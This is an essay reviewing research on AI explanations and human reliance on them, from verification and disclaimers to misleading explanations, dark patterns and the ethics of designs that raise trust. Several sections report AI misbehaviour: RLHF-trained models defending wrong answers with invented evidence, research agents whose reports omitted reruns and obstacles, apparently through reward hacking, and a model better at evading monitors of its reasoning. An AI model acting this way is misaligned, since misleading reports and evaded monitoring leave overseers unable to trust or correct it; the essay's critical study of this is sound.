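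Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five, and in all five the people and the system did better together than either alone. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three did, but people also achieved a gain when they saw only the system's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but five cases are not many, and Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after the results had been published.

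They also accept that an explanation can sometimes help by exposing a bad reason, such as when a system for detecting lung cancer highlights something outside the lung. They expect this to be rare, because systems often make mistakes for plausible reasons. An answer can also be right even when the reason is bad, and a user who rejects it has to start over.

Some of the experiments described earlier look like counterexamples to Fok and Weld's theory. Marks on scans helped radiologists without proving that anything was there. Written explanations seem to have helped students with LSAT questions, though not with visual puzzles, and Fok and Weld had classified an earlier set of LSAT explanations as unverifiable. Fok and Weld can answer that verification is a matter of degree, since a mark shows the radiologist where to look and a student can compare an argument with the passage. This is reasonable,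 but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any explanation that helps could count as having made verification easier. A fairer test would measure how quickly and accurately people can check each explanation, then use those measurements to predict which explanations will improve decisions.

Verifying a reason is also different from verifying an answer. The doctor can confirm in a minute that the mole's border is regular and that the record shows no growth. But in the invented clinic described earlier, 2 of the 40 moles with a regular border and no growth were melanomas. After confirming both facts, she should still put the chance of melanoma at 5%, and rereading the record won't lower it. If she feels she has verified the diagnosis itself, checking has made her trust it too much.

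Fok and Weld conclude that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether people can use it to verify the answer. The sentence about Ulm lets a reader verify the answer even if the system reached it in some other way. They add that faithful explanations may still help people learn over time what a system can do, which the doctor needs to know before seeing the next patient.

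### Making people think first

One way to get people to check advice is to use "cognitive forcing functions", which are features of a display that make people think about a case before they accept the advice. A system might show the doctor the classifier's diagnosis only after she enters her own, or only after a delay. Buçinca and colleagues tested such features in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that they significantly reduced overreliance compared with simply showing people explanations.

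According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary of the experiment, the designs also made people follow correct advice less often, and people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. If a design reduces how often people follow right advice as much as it reduces how often they follow wrong advice, they become more cautious but no better at telling the two apart. In *To Trust or to Think*, people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others, so this approach may give the least help to those most inclined to skip checking.

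Most experiments on appropriate reliance also ask participants to decide before seeing the system's advice, so many of the overreliance rates in this literature come from people who had to think about the case first. The rates may be higher in ordinary use, where a busy doctor can read the system's diagnosis before forming their own.

### Disclaimers, doubtful words and missing answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three other designs. They gave 400 people two LSAT questions and two photographs of jars, and asked how many chickpeas or jellybeans each jar held. Everyone answered alone, read advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. They controlled the advice on the LSAT questions so that it was right about half the time.

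One group saw the advice unchanged. A second also saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information. A third saw the advice with highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The fourth read an argument that supported an answer without stating it, so they had to work out the answer themselves. The table gives the LSAT results for cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

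| Advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Without the answer stated | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

The disclaimer was the only design that significantly improved the ratio between the two rates (p = 0.04). This is surprising, because the same sentence accompanied right and wrong advice and so gave no information about which was which. Perhaps it prompted people to reread the passage and check the argument. Checking was much harder with the jars, where many of the beans were hidden, and no design made people significantly better at distinguishing good advice from bad in that task.

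The disclaimer's success needs confirmation because it was measured on two LSAT questions, with about 170 decisions in that group. Leaving out the answer worked nearly as well. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may stop noticing a disclaimer that appears every time.

The other two designs took people significantly more time, and the effort sometimes put them off. With the jars, leaving out the final number raised the share of bad advice that people ignored completely from 15% to 43%, but it also lowered the share of good advice that influenced them at all from 91% to 67%. Many people apparently preferred their own guess to doing the sum.

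People found the advice less helpful with any of the three designs than with none. Highlighting was the least popular, since it also made the advice seem less accurate. It did little to help people judge the advice, so an unpopular design isn't necessarily useful. People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had judged the advice correctly. On the LSAT questions, it rose more when they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they had chosen correctly.

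### Putting the evidence within reach

Designers can also make checking easier. Kim and colleagues (2025) studied clickable sources in language models' answers to factual questions. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that these sources increased people's reliance on right answers and reduced their reliance on wrong ones, especially when the display also highlighted inconsistencies.

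However, people seldom opened the sources. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants clicked on at least one in only 22% to 28% of cases, and suggests that the sources' reputation may have had more influence than their contents. The researchers had chosen accurate sources, so trusting an unopened link did participants no harm. Outside an experiment, a linked page may be wrong or may not support the answer.

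Warren and colleagues put the evidence in the same window as the answer. They asked 208 people to assess a system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Participants could use the verdict or say that it needed more research, and they could open two documents on each claim with a click. This time, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

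People used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The gap between these rates was 37 to 39 points whether people saw reasons for the verdict, reasons for the system's uncertainty, or only the verdict and a certainty score. The score could not have helped them tell right verdicts from wrong ones, because the researchers had balanced high and low scores across both. People who saw no reasons must therefore have used the documents or their own knowledge. No group worked without the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap came from having them.

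Written reasons saved people some reading. Among people who saw only the verdict and score, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw reasons. The extra reading did not make the first group better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Reading less would be dangerous, however, if the reasons misrepresented the documents. People who trusted the system more also tended to use the documents less (r = −0.29), so those most at risk of overreliance may be the least likely to discover a misrepresentation.

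Law and colleagues tested a more precise kind of link. Their chatbot answers questions about how visitors behave on a website, such as what share of them abandon a purchase. Hovering over a number shows how the chatbot calculated it, for example which visitors it counted. In an experiment, 90 people rated the accuracy of ten statements, four of which were wrong, on a scale from −3 to +3.

| What people saw | Right statements | Wrong statements |
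|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Statement and program code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Statement and linked steps | 2.79 | −2.17 |

The linked steps look extremely effective, but the display marked every error in red, so people who rated those statements as wrong may only have believed the marking. The program code had no such marks and still significantly lowered the accuracy ratings of wrong statements, although over half the people who saw it had little or no programming experience. This is better evidence that people can find errors themselves when they see the working. The experiment measured only how accurate the statements seemed, so it doesn't show whether people would have made better decisions.

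*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 26 researchers at NASA, shows that doubt does not always change what people do. The researchers edited two texts that a language model had written about scientific papers on Mars exploration, and they could ask a chatbot about the papers. For one text, the chatbot's answers came with ordinary citations. For the other, the display divided the answers into separate claims, matched each claim with evidence from the papers, and listed relevant claims the chatbot had left out.

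The detailed display lowered trust in the model from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, and people found it less usable. But they kept about as much of the model's text either way. They had about 20 minutes for each text, and over half mentioned the lack of time. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". This fits the effort account, because the display made errors easier to find but did not make rewriting quicker. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not measure whether the edits corrected mistakes, so we can't tell whether the lower trust was better calibrated.

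People can also mistake a superficial feature for evidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) watched 23 experienced trivia players compete in teams with AI systems. When explanations referred to specific clues in the question, players were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer for a right one. But players also tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or wording similar to the question, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that an answer was right. The researchers did not vary the explanations, so systems that cited clues may have been better in other ways.

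### When the user cannot check

All these designs assume that the user could recognise a mistake if she looked. Fok and Weld note that verification requires enough knowledge of the task to recognise a correct solution. A patient can see that a highlighted patch covers his mole, but he can't tell whether the mole's border is regular enough. Even an expert may find it too much work to check a summary against a medical record that runs to thousands of pages.

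The user can still rely on a system's record. Fok and Weld argue that reliance is appropriate when the system is more likely to be right than the person. The user can refine this judgment if she knows when the system tends to fail, just as photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. She may also know which outputs to doubt. If the mole classifier almost never misses a melanoma but raises many false alarms, she can accept a "harmless" result and double-check a "suspicious" one.

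Gor and colleagues observed people learning from an AI teammate's record. In one part of their competition, players had to decide whether to let the AI answer before they knew what it would say, and they could silence one that performed badly. These decisions gained points for eight of the nine teams, and those eight obtained 79% of the greatest possible gain. Most silenced a bad teammate only after it had lost them points. Players also found out quickly whether each answer was right, which doctors often do not.

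When an output is too long to check in full, the user can check a random sample. Suppose a language model summarises a patient's record in 100 statements and 5 are wrong. A doctor who checks 10 at random has only a 42% chance of finding at least one mistake, and she would have to check 45 to raise this to 95%. From a sample she can estimate how far to trust the summary as a whole, but she can't tell which unchecked statements are wrong.

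She could also ask a second system to check the first, but the two may make the same mistakes. Gor and colleagues found that players were more likely to give up a right answer when both AI teammates agreed on a wrong one. A second system's approval is good evidence only if its errors are largely independent of the first system's.

Users can often check an expert system only imperfectly, so they need to know how much weight to give their own doubts. Suppose a classifier correctly diagnoses 950 of 1,000 moles. A doctor finds fault with the classifier's explanation in 40 of the 50 wrong cases, but also in 95 of the right ones. Her check is informative, because the classifier is right in only 70% of the 135 cases she doubts, compared with 99% of the others. Yet if she reversed the diagnosis whenever she had doubts, she would correct 40 mistakes and make 95 new ones, leaving only 895 correct diagnoses.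 If she instead ordered biopsies in those 135 cases, and the biopsies gave the correct result, 990 patients would get the right diagnosis.

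## How explanations make systems look more trustworthy than they are

An automated system's explanations for wrong diagnoses often look as good as its explanations for right ones, even when nobody meant to mislead the doctor. Developers may also have trained the system to win people's approval, which can reward convincing answers over correct ones. Some people also profit from making a poor system look good.

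### Reasons without content

*The mindlessness of ostensibly thoughtful action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports the best-known experiment on empty reasons. An experimenter approached people who were about to use a photocopier and asked to go first. The experimenter gave no reason, a real reason (being in a rush) or an empty one (having to make copies). Psychologists call the empty kind placebic, because it resembles a reason the way a placebo resembles a medicine. The table shows the share of people who agreed.

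| Reason given | 5 pages to copy | 20 pages to copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Has to make copies | 93% | 24% |
| Is in a rush | 94% | 42% |

When the request was to copy five pages, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. For 20 pages it worked no better than giving no reason, so people apparently began to consider the reason when agreeing would take more of their time. The groups were small, and the rise from 60% to 93% was a change from 9 of 15 people to 14 of 15. In a partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, Folkes (1985) found that people were less willing to agree when the reason was something the person asking could have controlled. People were probably paying more attention than Langer and colleagues thought.

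Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the same idea on an algorithm in *The impact of placebic explanations on trust in intelligent systems*. Thirty people used a prototype that gave nutrition advice, with real explanations, placebic explanations or none. Those who saw placebic explanations reported about as much trust as those who saw real ones. A placebic explanation from the mole classifier might be "The system classified this mole as harmless because its analysis indicated a harmless mole." That sentence would fit every mole the system classified as harmless, including those it classified wrongly.

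With about ten people in each group, this experiment would usually have missed a difference smaller than about 0.9 standard deviations, so it can't show that the two kinds of explanation work equally well. Lai and Tan's hotel-review study is better evidence, because highlighting random words gave people most of the benefit of real highlighting. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) also cites user studies in which merely adding explanations raised trust and made decisions seem fairer. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze tasks, however, tedious written directions did not make people accept more wrong suggestions.

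Whether an empty reason worked at the photocopier depended on how much agreeing inconvenienced the person asked, so the 20-page result doesn't show that empty reasons fail when the stakes are high. If the doctor agrees with a verdict of "harmless", she avoids doing a biopsy and the patient bears the risk. Agreeing is easy for her, as it was for the people who let someone copy five pages.

### Explainability pitfalls

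People can read too much into an explanation even when nobody intended it to be empty. In *Explainability Pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl (2021) use the title term for unanticipated harmful effects of explanations that occur without any intention to manipulate users. They contrast pitfalls with dark patterns, which are deliberately deceptive designs.

In their case study, people with and without a background in AI judged robots that explained their actions in different ways. One robot gave only the numerical values it had calculated for its possible moves, which the designers had shown for the sake of openness. The numbers showed which move the robot rated highest but not why, yet both groups trusted them more than they had reason to. Those who knew about AI took the numbers as a sign of sound calculation that they could work with, while the others took them as a sign of intelligence.

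Something similar could happen with the mole classifier. Suppose its display lists "border regularity 0.83, colour variation 0.12". A doctor who doesn't know what scale these numbers are on, or what values are usual for melanomas, learns almost nothing from them, but the numbers may still make the diagnosis look measured instead of guessed.

The same display can be a pitfall or a dark pattern, depending on whether its developers intended it to create unwarranted trust, and the doctor can't tell which she is looking at. Developers who mean well can find pitfalls by testing a display on users before releasing it, and Ehsan and Riedl propose preventive measures in research, in design and in how organisations work. These measures won't stop a company that has tested the display, seen that users trust it too much and decided to keep it.

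The distinction is also less clear than it looks. A developer might try ten versions of a written explanation and keep the one users rate highest, without asking why. If that version also sounds the most certain, the developer has unintentionally selected for unwarranted trust. Modern language models are trained with an automated version of this process.

### Training for approval

Developers often finish a language model's training with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more common. This works well as long as people prefer answers because they are right. On hard questions, raters with little time will sometimes prefer a wrong answer that is well argued, and training then rewards the model for arguing a wrong answer well.

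In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn to mislead people in ordinary training, where nobody is trying to produce a deceptive model. They compared models before and after this training on questions about long passages and on programming problems. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. After training, the models convinced people more often but were no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the reading questions and 18.3% for the programs.

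Training changed how the models argued. On the reading questions, they defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence and with consistent but fallacious arguments. Their programs became harder to read, and some that were partly wrong still passed the simple tests that people tried on them. The models were small even for 2024. Because the raters had too little time to read everything, the result applies most directly to users in a hurry.

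In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues found that training on human feedback made models more indifferent to whether their statements were true. One of the behaviors they studied was paltering, or misleading someone with statements that are literally true. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in a product with hundreds of millions of users, because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company thought that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

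Making a model more persuasive does not always harm the people who read its arguments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two models argue for opposite answers to a question about a story that the judge had not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, probably because a true answer is easier to defend than a false one when an opponent can attack it. Judges could also see which quotations really came from the story.

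So an explanation trained for approval is most dangerous when it is the only one the user reads. The doctor examining the mole sees an argument for only one diagnosis. If a second system had to argue for melanoma, it would point to the mole's recent growth, and the doctor could weigh that against the first system's smooth argument about the regular border.

### What AI agents leave out of their reports

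Users now give whole projects to AI agents, systems that work for hours on their own, run programs and then report what they did. The report explains the result and is often the only part of the work that anyone reads.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two agents to invent a better method of training language models. The agents ran Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent one, devised by people, that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method achieved no improvement.

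Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, so chance alone would sooner or later produce a good score. If a useless method's scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level. A reader who sees only the best score will mistake this for progress. In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of its measures, and Sol didn't mention them.

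The write-ups also described the new mechanisms in detail, although these did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. The texts misled by omission, although Owen and Bye note that they were not directly untrue. This is close to the paltering that Liang and colleagues studied. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had evidently memorised. Its report did not mention that method either.

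The reason the agents wrote like this is less clear. Records of their reasoning show that both recognised the reruns would inflate their scores. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. But they leave open how far it was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The test covered only one research problem, so it doesn't show how often agents' reports are misleading in general.

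OpenAI has found related omissions in its own models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's programming agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the models' testing, covers the subject in a section titled "Blocker Deception".

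An omission of this kind is hard for a user to catch. Suppose an agent is summarising a patient's history and can't open the file from her previous hospital. If it summarises the other files accurately, the summary will pass any check of its statements, including the random sampling described earlier. The doctor would have to notice that something was missing. Checking the agent's actions is more useful here than checking its summary.

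Epoch AI's reviewers could make such a check because they had the agents' reasoning and program files. Such checks may become harder. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

### An explanation that matches every output

Omission can also mislead people about what a system bases its decisions on. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, set out to show that someone could deliberately use an explanation to win trust for a system that its users would reject. They began by defining what makes an explanation misleading. Write B for the system and E for the explanation, and let

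T(E) = 1 if the user trusts the system after seeing the explanation, and 0 if not

T*(B) = 1 if the system is in fact trustworthy, and 0 if not.

An explanation is misleading if the judgment people make from it about whether to trust the system, T(E), differs from the one they would make if they knew how the system works, T*(B). To find T*(B) in practice, researchers show people the system's real rules and ask whether they trust it. The definition doesn't depend on the explainer's intentions, and it covers errors in both directions, so an explanation that turned people against a good system would also be misleading.

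One might hope to rule out such explanations by demanding high fidelity, which is the share of the system's outputs that the explanation matches. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that even perfect fidelity is not enough. Their proof uses two features that always have the same value, one that users want the system to consider and one that they consider forbidden. The system uses only the forbidden feature:

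B(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

The explanation uses only the acceptable one:

E(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

Since x₁ = x₂ in every case, the two always agree, so comparing their outputs on these cases cannot show that the explanation names the wrong feature.

In a hypothetical example, a bank's system refuses every applicant from an ethnic minority. In the bank's records, all 300 minority applicants happen to have a short credit history, and all 700 others have a long one. The bank explains that its system refuses people with a short credit history.

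| Applicant | Credit history | Number in the records | System's decision | Decision by the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Long | 700 | Approve | Approve |
| Minority | Short | 300 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Majority | Short | 0 | Approve | Refuse |
| Minority | Long | 0 | Refuse | Approve |

The explanation matches all 1,000 decisions. It is wrong about both kinds of applicant in the last two rows, but the records contain no applicants of either kind. A minority applicant who believes the explanation might spend years building up a credit history, apply again and be refused again.

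Perfect correlations are rare in real records, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also proved a more general result. It applies when other features allow a good guess at the forbidden one, as a postcode may reveal a person's race. Let a be the share of cases in which the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the system. Let b be the share in which the system disagrees with the best substitute that avoids forbidden features. Let c be the fidelity lost by using only acceptable features to explain that substitute. Then some acceptable-looking explanation disagrees with the system in at most

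a + 2b + c

of all cases. If a is 1%, b is 2% and c is 1%, the bound is 6%. Users who would accept an explanation that fails to match one output in ten could be misled. This assumes that people judge explanations by which features appear in them and by overall fidelity, which Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested.

In the two-feature case, an explanation can mislead without bad intent. A method that only maximises fidelity can't distinguish the true feature from its double, so it may pick the wrong one by chance. A developer who chooses among explanations with equal fidelity by asking users which they like will tend to pick the more acceptable feature every time. This is an extreme form of Herman's worry about testing explanations on people.

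The last two rows of the table also suggest the remedy. An investigator can invent a minority applicant with a long credit history, submit the case to the system and see what it decides. Changing one feature while holding the other fixed separates the two accounts, which ordinary records could not do, however many there were. But this requires access to the system, and a rejected applicant usually has only the letter.

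### The bail experiment

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested their ideas on bail, the decision whether to release a defendant before trial. They used records of about 32,000 defendants whom American courts had released between 1990 and 2009, with 37 facts about each. Defendants counted as risky if they had fled or committed a new crime.

The researchers recruited 47 law students, who all said they were at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions. In a first survey, the students most wanted a system to use previous jail terms and previous failures to appear in court. Race and gender were the facts they most clearly wanted left out. The researchers then built a system that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted included. It was correct for 83% of defendants outside its training data.

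The 41 students might have discovered this after some weeks of practice with the system, but they had only a page of rules. Each student saw either the system's real rules or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the system enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Trusted the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
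| The real rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second explanation | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third explanation | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

All four groups judged the same system. Students who saw race and gender in the rules nearly always rejected it, and most of those who did not see them accepted it. Their written reasons also mostly concerned race and gender. The researchers had warned them that the explanations described correlations, not causes, but the warning evidently did not help much. Requiring higher fidelity would not have helped either, because the most misleading explanation's fidelity was within a percentage point of that of the explanation that showed race.

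The groups were tiny. The percentages fit 1 student in 11, 1 in 10, 7 in 10 and 8 in 9, which accounts for 40 of the 41 participants. The gap between 9.1% and 88% is much too large to be chance, but its size is very uncertain. If 8 of 9 students trusted the system, the true share who would trust it could be anywhere from about half to nearly all. The often-quoted claim that the explanation made people 9.8 times as likely to trust the system is therefore more precise than the experiment can support. The difference between 70% and 88% is only a student or two, so the experiment doesn't show that adding the welcome facts made the explanation more persuasive than leaving out the unwelcome ones.

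One could object that the explanation hid very little. Rules without race or gender reproduce 98.2% of the system's outputs, so a system that really followed those rules would have treated almost all these defendants the same way. The explanation did describe the results accurately, but the students were apparently judging whether the system used race, and on that point it left them with a false belief. The objection does expose a weakness in how the students judged. A list of rules that never mentions race can still produce very different results for different races, because other facts carry the same information. Someone worried about unequal results should compare the results themselves.

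As one possible remedy, Lakkaraju and Bastani let the six remaining students question the system through an explanation tool, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six then trusted the system, close to the share among students who saw the real rules. This result is at most encouraging, because with six people the true share could be as high as about 64%.

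Asking questions also helps only people who know what to ask. Race and gender are obvious things to ask about in a bail decision, but a doctor would be much less likely to ask whether the mole classifier had reacted to a ruler or a sticker in the photograph. The answers in this test came from researchers who wanted them to be accurate, but a company that has chosen a misleading explanation may also control the tool that answers questions about it. Other researchers have shown that the owner of a system can sometimes make the tools used to audit it give false results.

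### Arguments for false headlines

A language model can write a deceptive explanation for any claim in seconds. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry et al., 2024) measured how such explanations affect people's beliefs. The study's 1,192 participants made 23,840 judgments about statements such as news headlines. An AI system labelled each statement true or false, with or without an explanation. Some of the systems were honest, while others gave the wrong label and an explanation supporting it.

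Wrong labels with explanations raised belief in false headlines and lowered belief in true ones more than wrong labels alone did. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not reliably protected, and neither were those who trusted AI less. Similarly, when members of the public judged moles, wrong diagnoses did more damage if they came with written reasons.

Danry and colleagues also found deceptive explanations more persuasive than honest ones. This may be because the deceptive ones had more room to change people's minds, rather than because lies are inherently more convincing. Suppose people start out 70% sure of true headlines. An honest system can raise this by at most 30 points, while a deceptive one can lower it by up to 70, even if their explanations are equally well written.

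Deceptive explanations did become less credible when they were logically invalid, meaning that the reason given would not support the verdict even if it were true. An example is "This headline is false because the newspaper is based in Chicago." A reader can notice this flaw without knowing any facts about the story. The finding also qualifies the lesson of the photocopier study, since people who were asked to judge a statement gave less credit to an irrelevant reason. But checking the logic is a limited defence, because a language model can easily be made to produce valid arguments from false premises. To reject those, the reader has to know or look up whether the premises are true.

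### Dark patterns

A company can keep users from learning something unwelcome even when its explanations are true. Designers use the term "dark patterns" for interface features that push people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to end. In *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems* (2019), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues argued that explanations could become dark patterns too, because companies often have commercial reasons not to reveal how their systems work.

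They took five families of dark patterns known from ordinary websites and worked out what each would mean for explanations. Two of them, nagging and obstruction, wear users down. A bank that uses nagging might interrupt an applicant's attempts to find out why it refused her, or keep asking her to confirm that she is satisfied. A bank that uses obstruction might split the explanation across six menus, so that she has to open them all to read it.

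Sneaking is closer to the bail experiment because it hides or disguises what matters. The bank might bury the decisive factor in a list of 60, or use the explanation mainly to advertise how advanced its system is. Interface interference uses layout for the same purpose, for instance by printing the flattering reasons in large type and the doubtful ones in grey. The last family, forced action, makes people give something up to get an explanation, such as access to more of their personal data.

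Chromik and colleagues described what could happen but did not count how often it does. Some of these designs would reduce trust, because an applicant who has opened six menus is unlikely to trust the bank more. The designs that make a system look more trustworthy than it is mostly select or decorate information, and they are harder to notice.

*Monetizing Explainable AI* considers what would happen if companies earned money from explanations by selling advertising alongside them. An applicant who was refused a loan might have been accepted with a higher income, a smaller loan request or another qualification. All three explanations are true, but a college that sells courses would pay to advertise only beside the third. The paper warns that explanations could serve such outside interests at the user's expense, and that a provider who knew enough about people's biases and their ideas of how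 algorithms work could design explanations to produce unwarranted trust. It compares this to the way fraudsters trick people into revealing their passwords.

A provider can also exploit the assumption that a system will stay the same. Suppose the bank truthfully tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. She takes a second job and reapplies a year later with that income, but the bank has replaced its model and the new one requires £50,000. The explanation was faithful when she received it. She trusted that it would still hold, and the letter gave her no warning that the requirement might change.

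## Whether it is wrong to design explanations that raise trust

Once a company learns that written reasons make doctors trust a mole classifier, it can add them whether or not the classifier works well. Critics see this as manipulation, but the company may see it as ordinary design, like choosing a readable typeface.

### O'Neill on trust as an aim

The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2013), in *What we don't understand about trust*, called increasing trust for its own sake "a stupid aim", because sensible people want to trust only where trust is deserved. For example, the clients of the fraudster Bernard Madoff would have been better off trusting him less.

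O'Neill also doubts that an organisation can rebuild trust, since trust is something other people give. It can only be trustworthy and offer usable evidence that it is. In her view, good evidence comes from making oneself vulnerable, as a shop does when it promises to take back goods. The maker of a mole classifier could promise to compensate patients whose melanomas the classifier missed. If one classifier misses 25% of melanomas and another misses 5%, the promise would cost the first maker five times as much for the same number of patients. Both makers would spend the same on a well-written reason, so it is weak evidence of which classifier is better.

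In the Times Higher Education interview *Onora O'Neill*, O'Neill suggests that the supposed crisis of trust may largely be a matter of what people tell pollsters. People say they don't trust hospital consultants, but they want their operations and are cross when they are delayed. A company that sees low scores on a trust questionnaire might therefore try to persuade doctors who already use its classifier to trust it.

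Cheon argues that the moral obligation is to make a system trustworthy, and that explanations matter because they help people see whether it is. Raising people's trust may be good for business, but that doesn't create a moral obligation to explain the system. So a company can't defend a misleading explanation by saying it owed its users an explanation.

### Why it might be wrong

A reason gives the doctor something to assess. If a sentence that would fit every mole makes her trust a diagnosis more, she did not change her mind by assessing the evidence. Raising her trust this way on purpose is manipulation, because it bypasses her judgment. It is also deception if it leaves her with a false belief, such as that the classifier examined the mole's border. A company can manipulate people without saying anything false, as with some of the dark patterns described earlier.

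The company might reply that every display influences people in ways they don't notice. That is true, but only some of those influences help the doctor judge the system's reasons. Large type helps because it makes good and bad reasons equally easy to read, while a confident tone that never varies makes it harder to tell them apart.

Another objection is that people can only accept a risk they know about. Suppose the written reasons convince the doctor that the classifier is right 95% of the time, when it is right only 80% of the time. She has accepted one wrong diagnosis in 20, but the actual rate is one in five. Her patient bears most of that risk and has never seen the explanation.

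Explanations can also shift blame. After a missed melanoma, the hospital can say that the doctor saw the classifier's reason and was free to overrule it. But if the reason would have looked just as convincing for a correct diagnosis, it didn't help her catch the error and only made her look more careless afterwards. Johannes Walter, an economics researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, warns that too many people treat human oversight as a cure-all and stop worrying about the AI once someone is watching it.

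The last objection concerns what happens when many companies design explanations to raise trust. Suppose hospitals choose a classifier by asking doctors which one they trust. A company can spend its budget on photographs of dark skin, which would make the classifier more accurate, or on better-written explanations, which doctors will notice immediately. If the explanations win more sales, companies that pay for photographs will lose business to companies that don't. Critics of talk about "trustworthy AI" worry about ethics washing, in which an organisation uses the language of ethics to look responsible without changing what it does. Explanations can be used this way because they can make a poorly trained system look careful or, as in the bail experiment, hide a forbidden factor. The objection applies even to an embellishment that harms no patient, since it still rewards companies for work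 on explanations that doesn't improve the classifier.

### The case for reassuring people

The best argument for designing explanations that raise trust is that distrust can also kill patients, for example when doctors ignore a classifier that finds melanomas they miss. The experiments on head scans showed that clinicians do reject good advice. O'Neill grants in the interview that being trustworthy without being trusted is a miserable position. But a machine isn't miserable, and distrusting it doesn't wrong it in the way that a patient wrongs a competent doctor by distrusting her because of her race, so the case for reassurance has to rest on the harm to patients.

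Defenders can add that every explanation leaves something out, and that it seems arbitrary to allow every principle of selection except what users find convincing. But a designer who selects for relevance leaves out only facts that wouldn't change the doctor's decision, while one who selects for approval leaves out a fact because it would change that decision. For example, "The classifier has rarely seen skin like this patient's" is short and relevant, but a designer selecting for approval would cut it first.

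Users often want brevity as well. A doctor with a full waiting room may skip a long explanation, even an honest one. This is a good reason to keep explanations short, but not to make them flattering. "Right in 19 of 20 photographs like this one" takes no longer to read than a reassuring sentence about the border, and she learns more from it.

### A sound system and a weak one

Suppose doctors at two hospitals, working alone, judge 80% of moles correctly. One hospital's classifier is right 95% of the time, and the other's is right 60% of the time. With a plain display, doctors at both hospitals follow the classifier for 400 of every 1,000 patients and use their own judgment for the rest. A more appealing display, which gives a fluent reason in the same style for every diagnosis, raises this to 800. The doctors can't tell which diagnoses to doubt with either display.

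| Classifier | Correct diagnoses, plain display | Correct diagnoses, appealing display |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 860 | 920 |
| Weak | 720 | 640 |

If only results matter, the appealing display is good at the first hospital and bad at the second. Even at the first, some patients do worse. If the doctors' errors are independent of the classifier's, 76 patients gain from the change, while 16 get a wrong diagnosis that their doctor would have got right.

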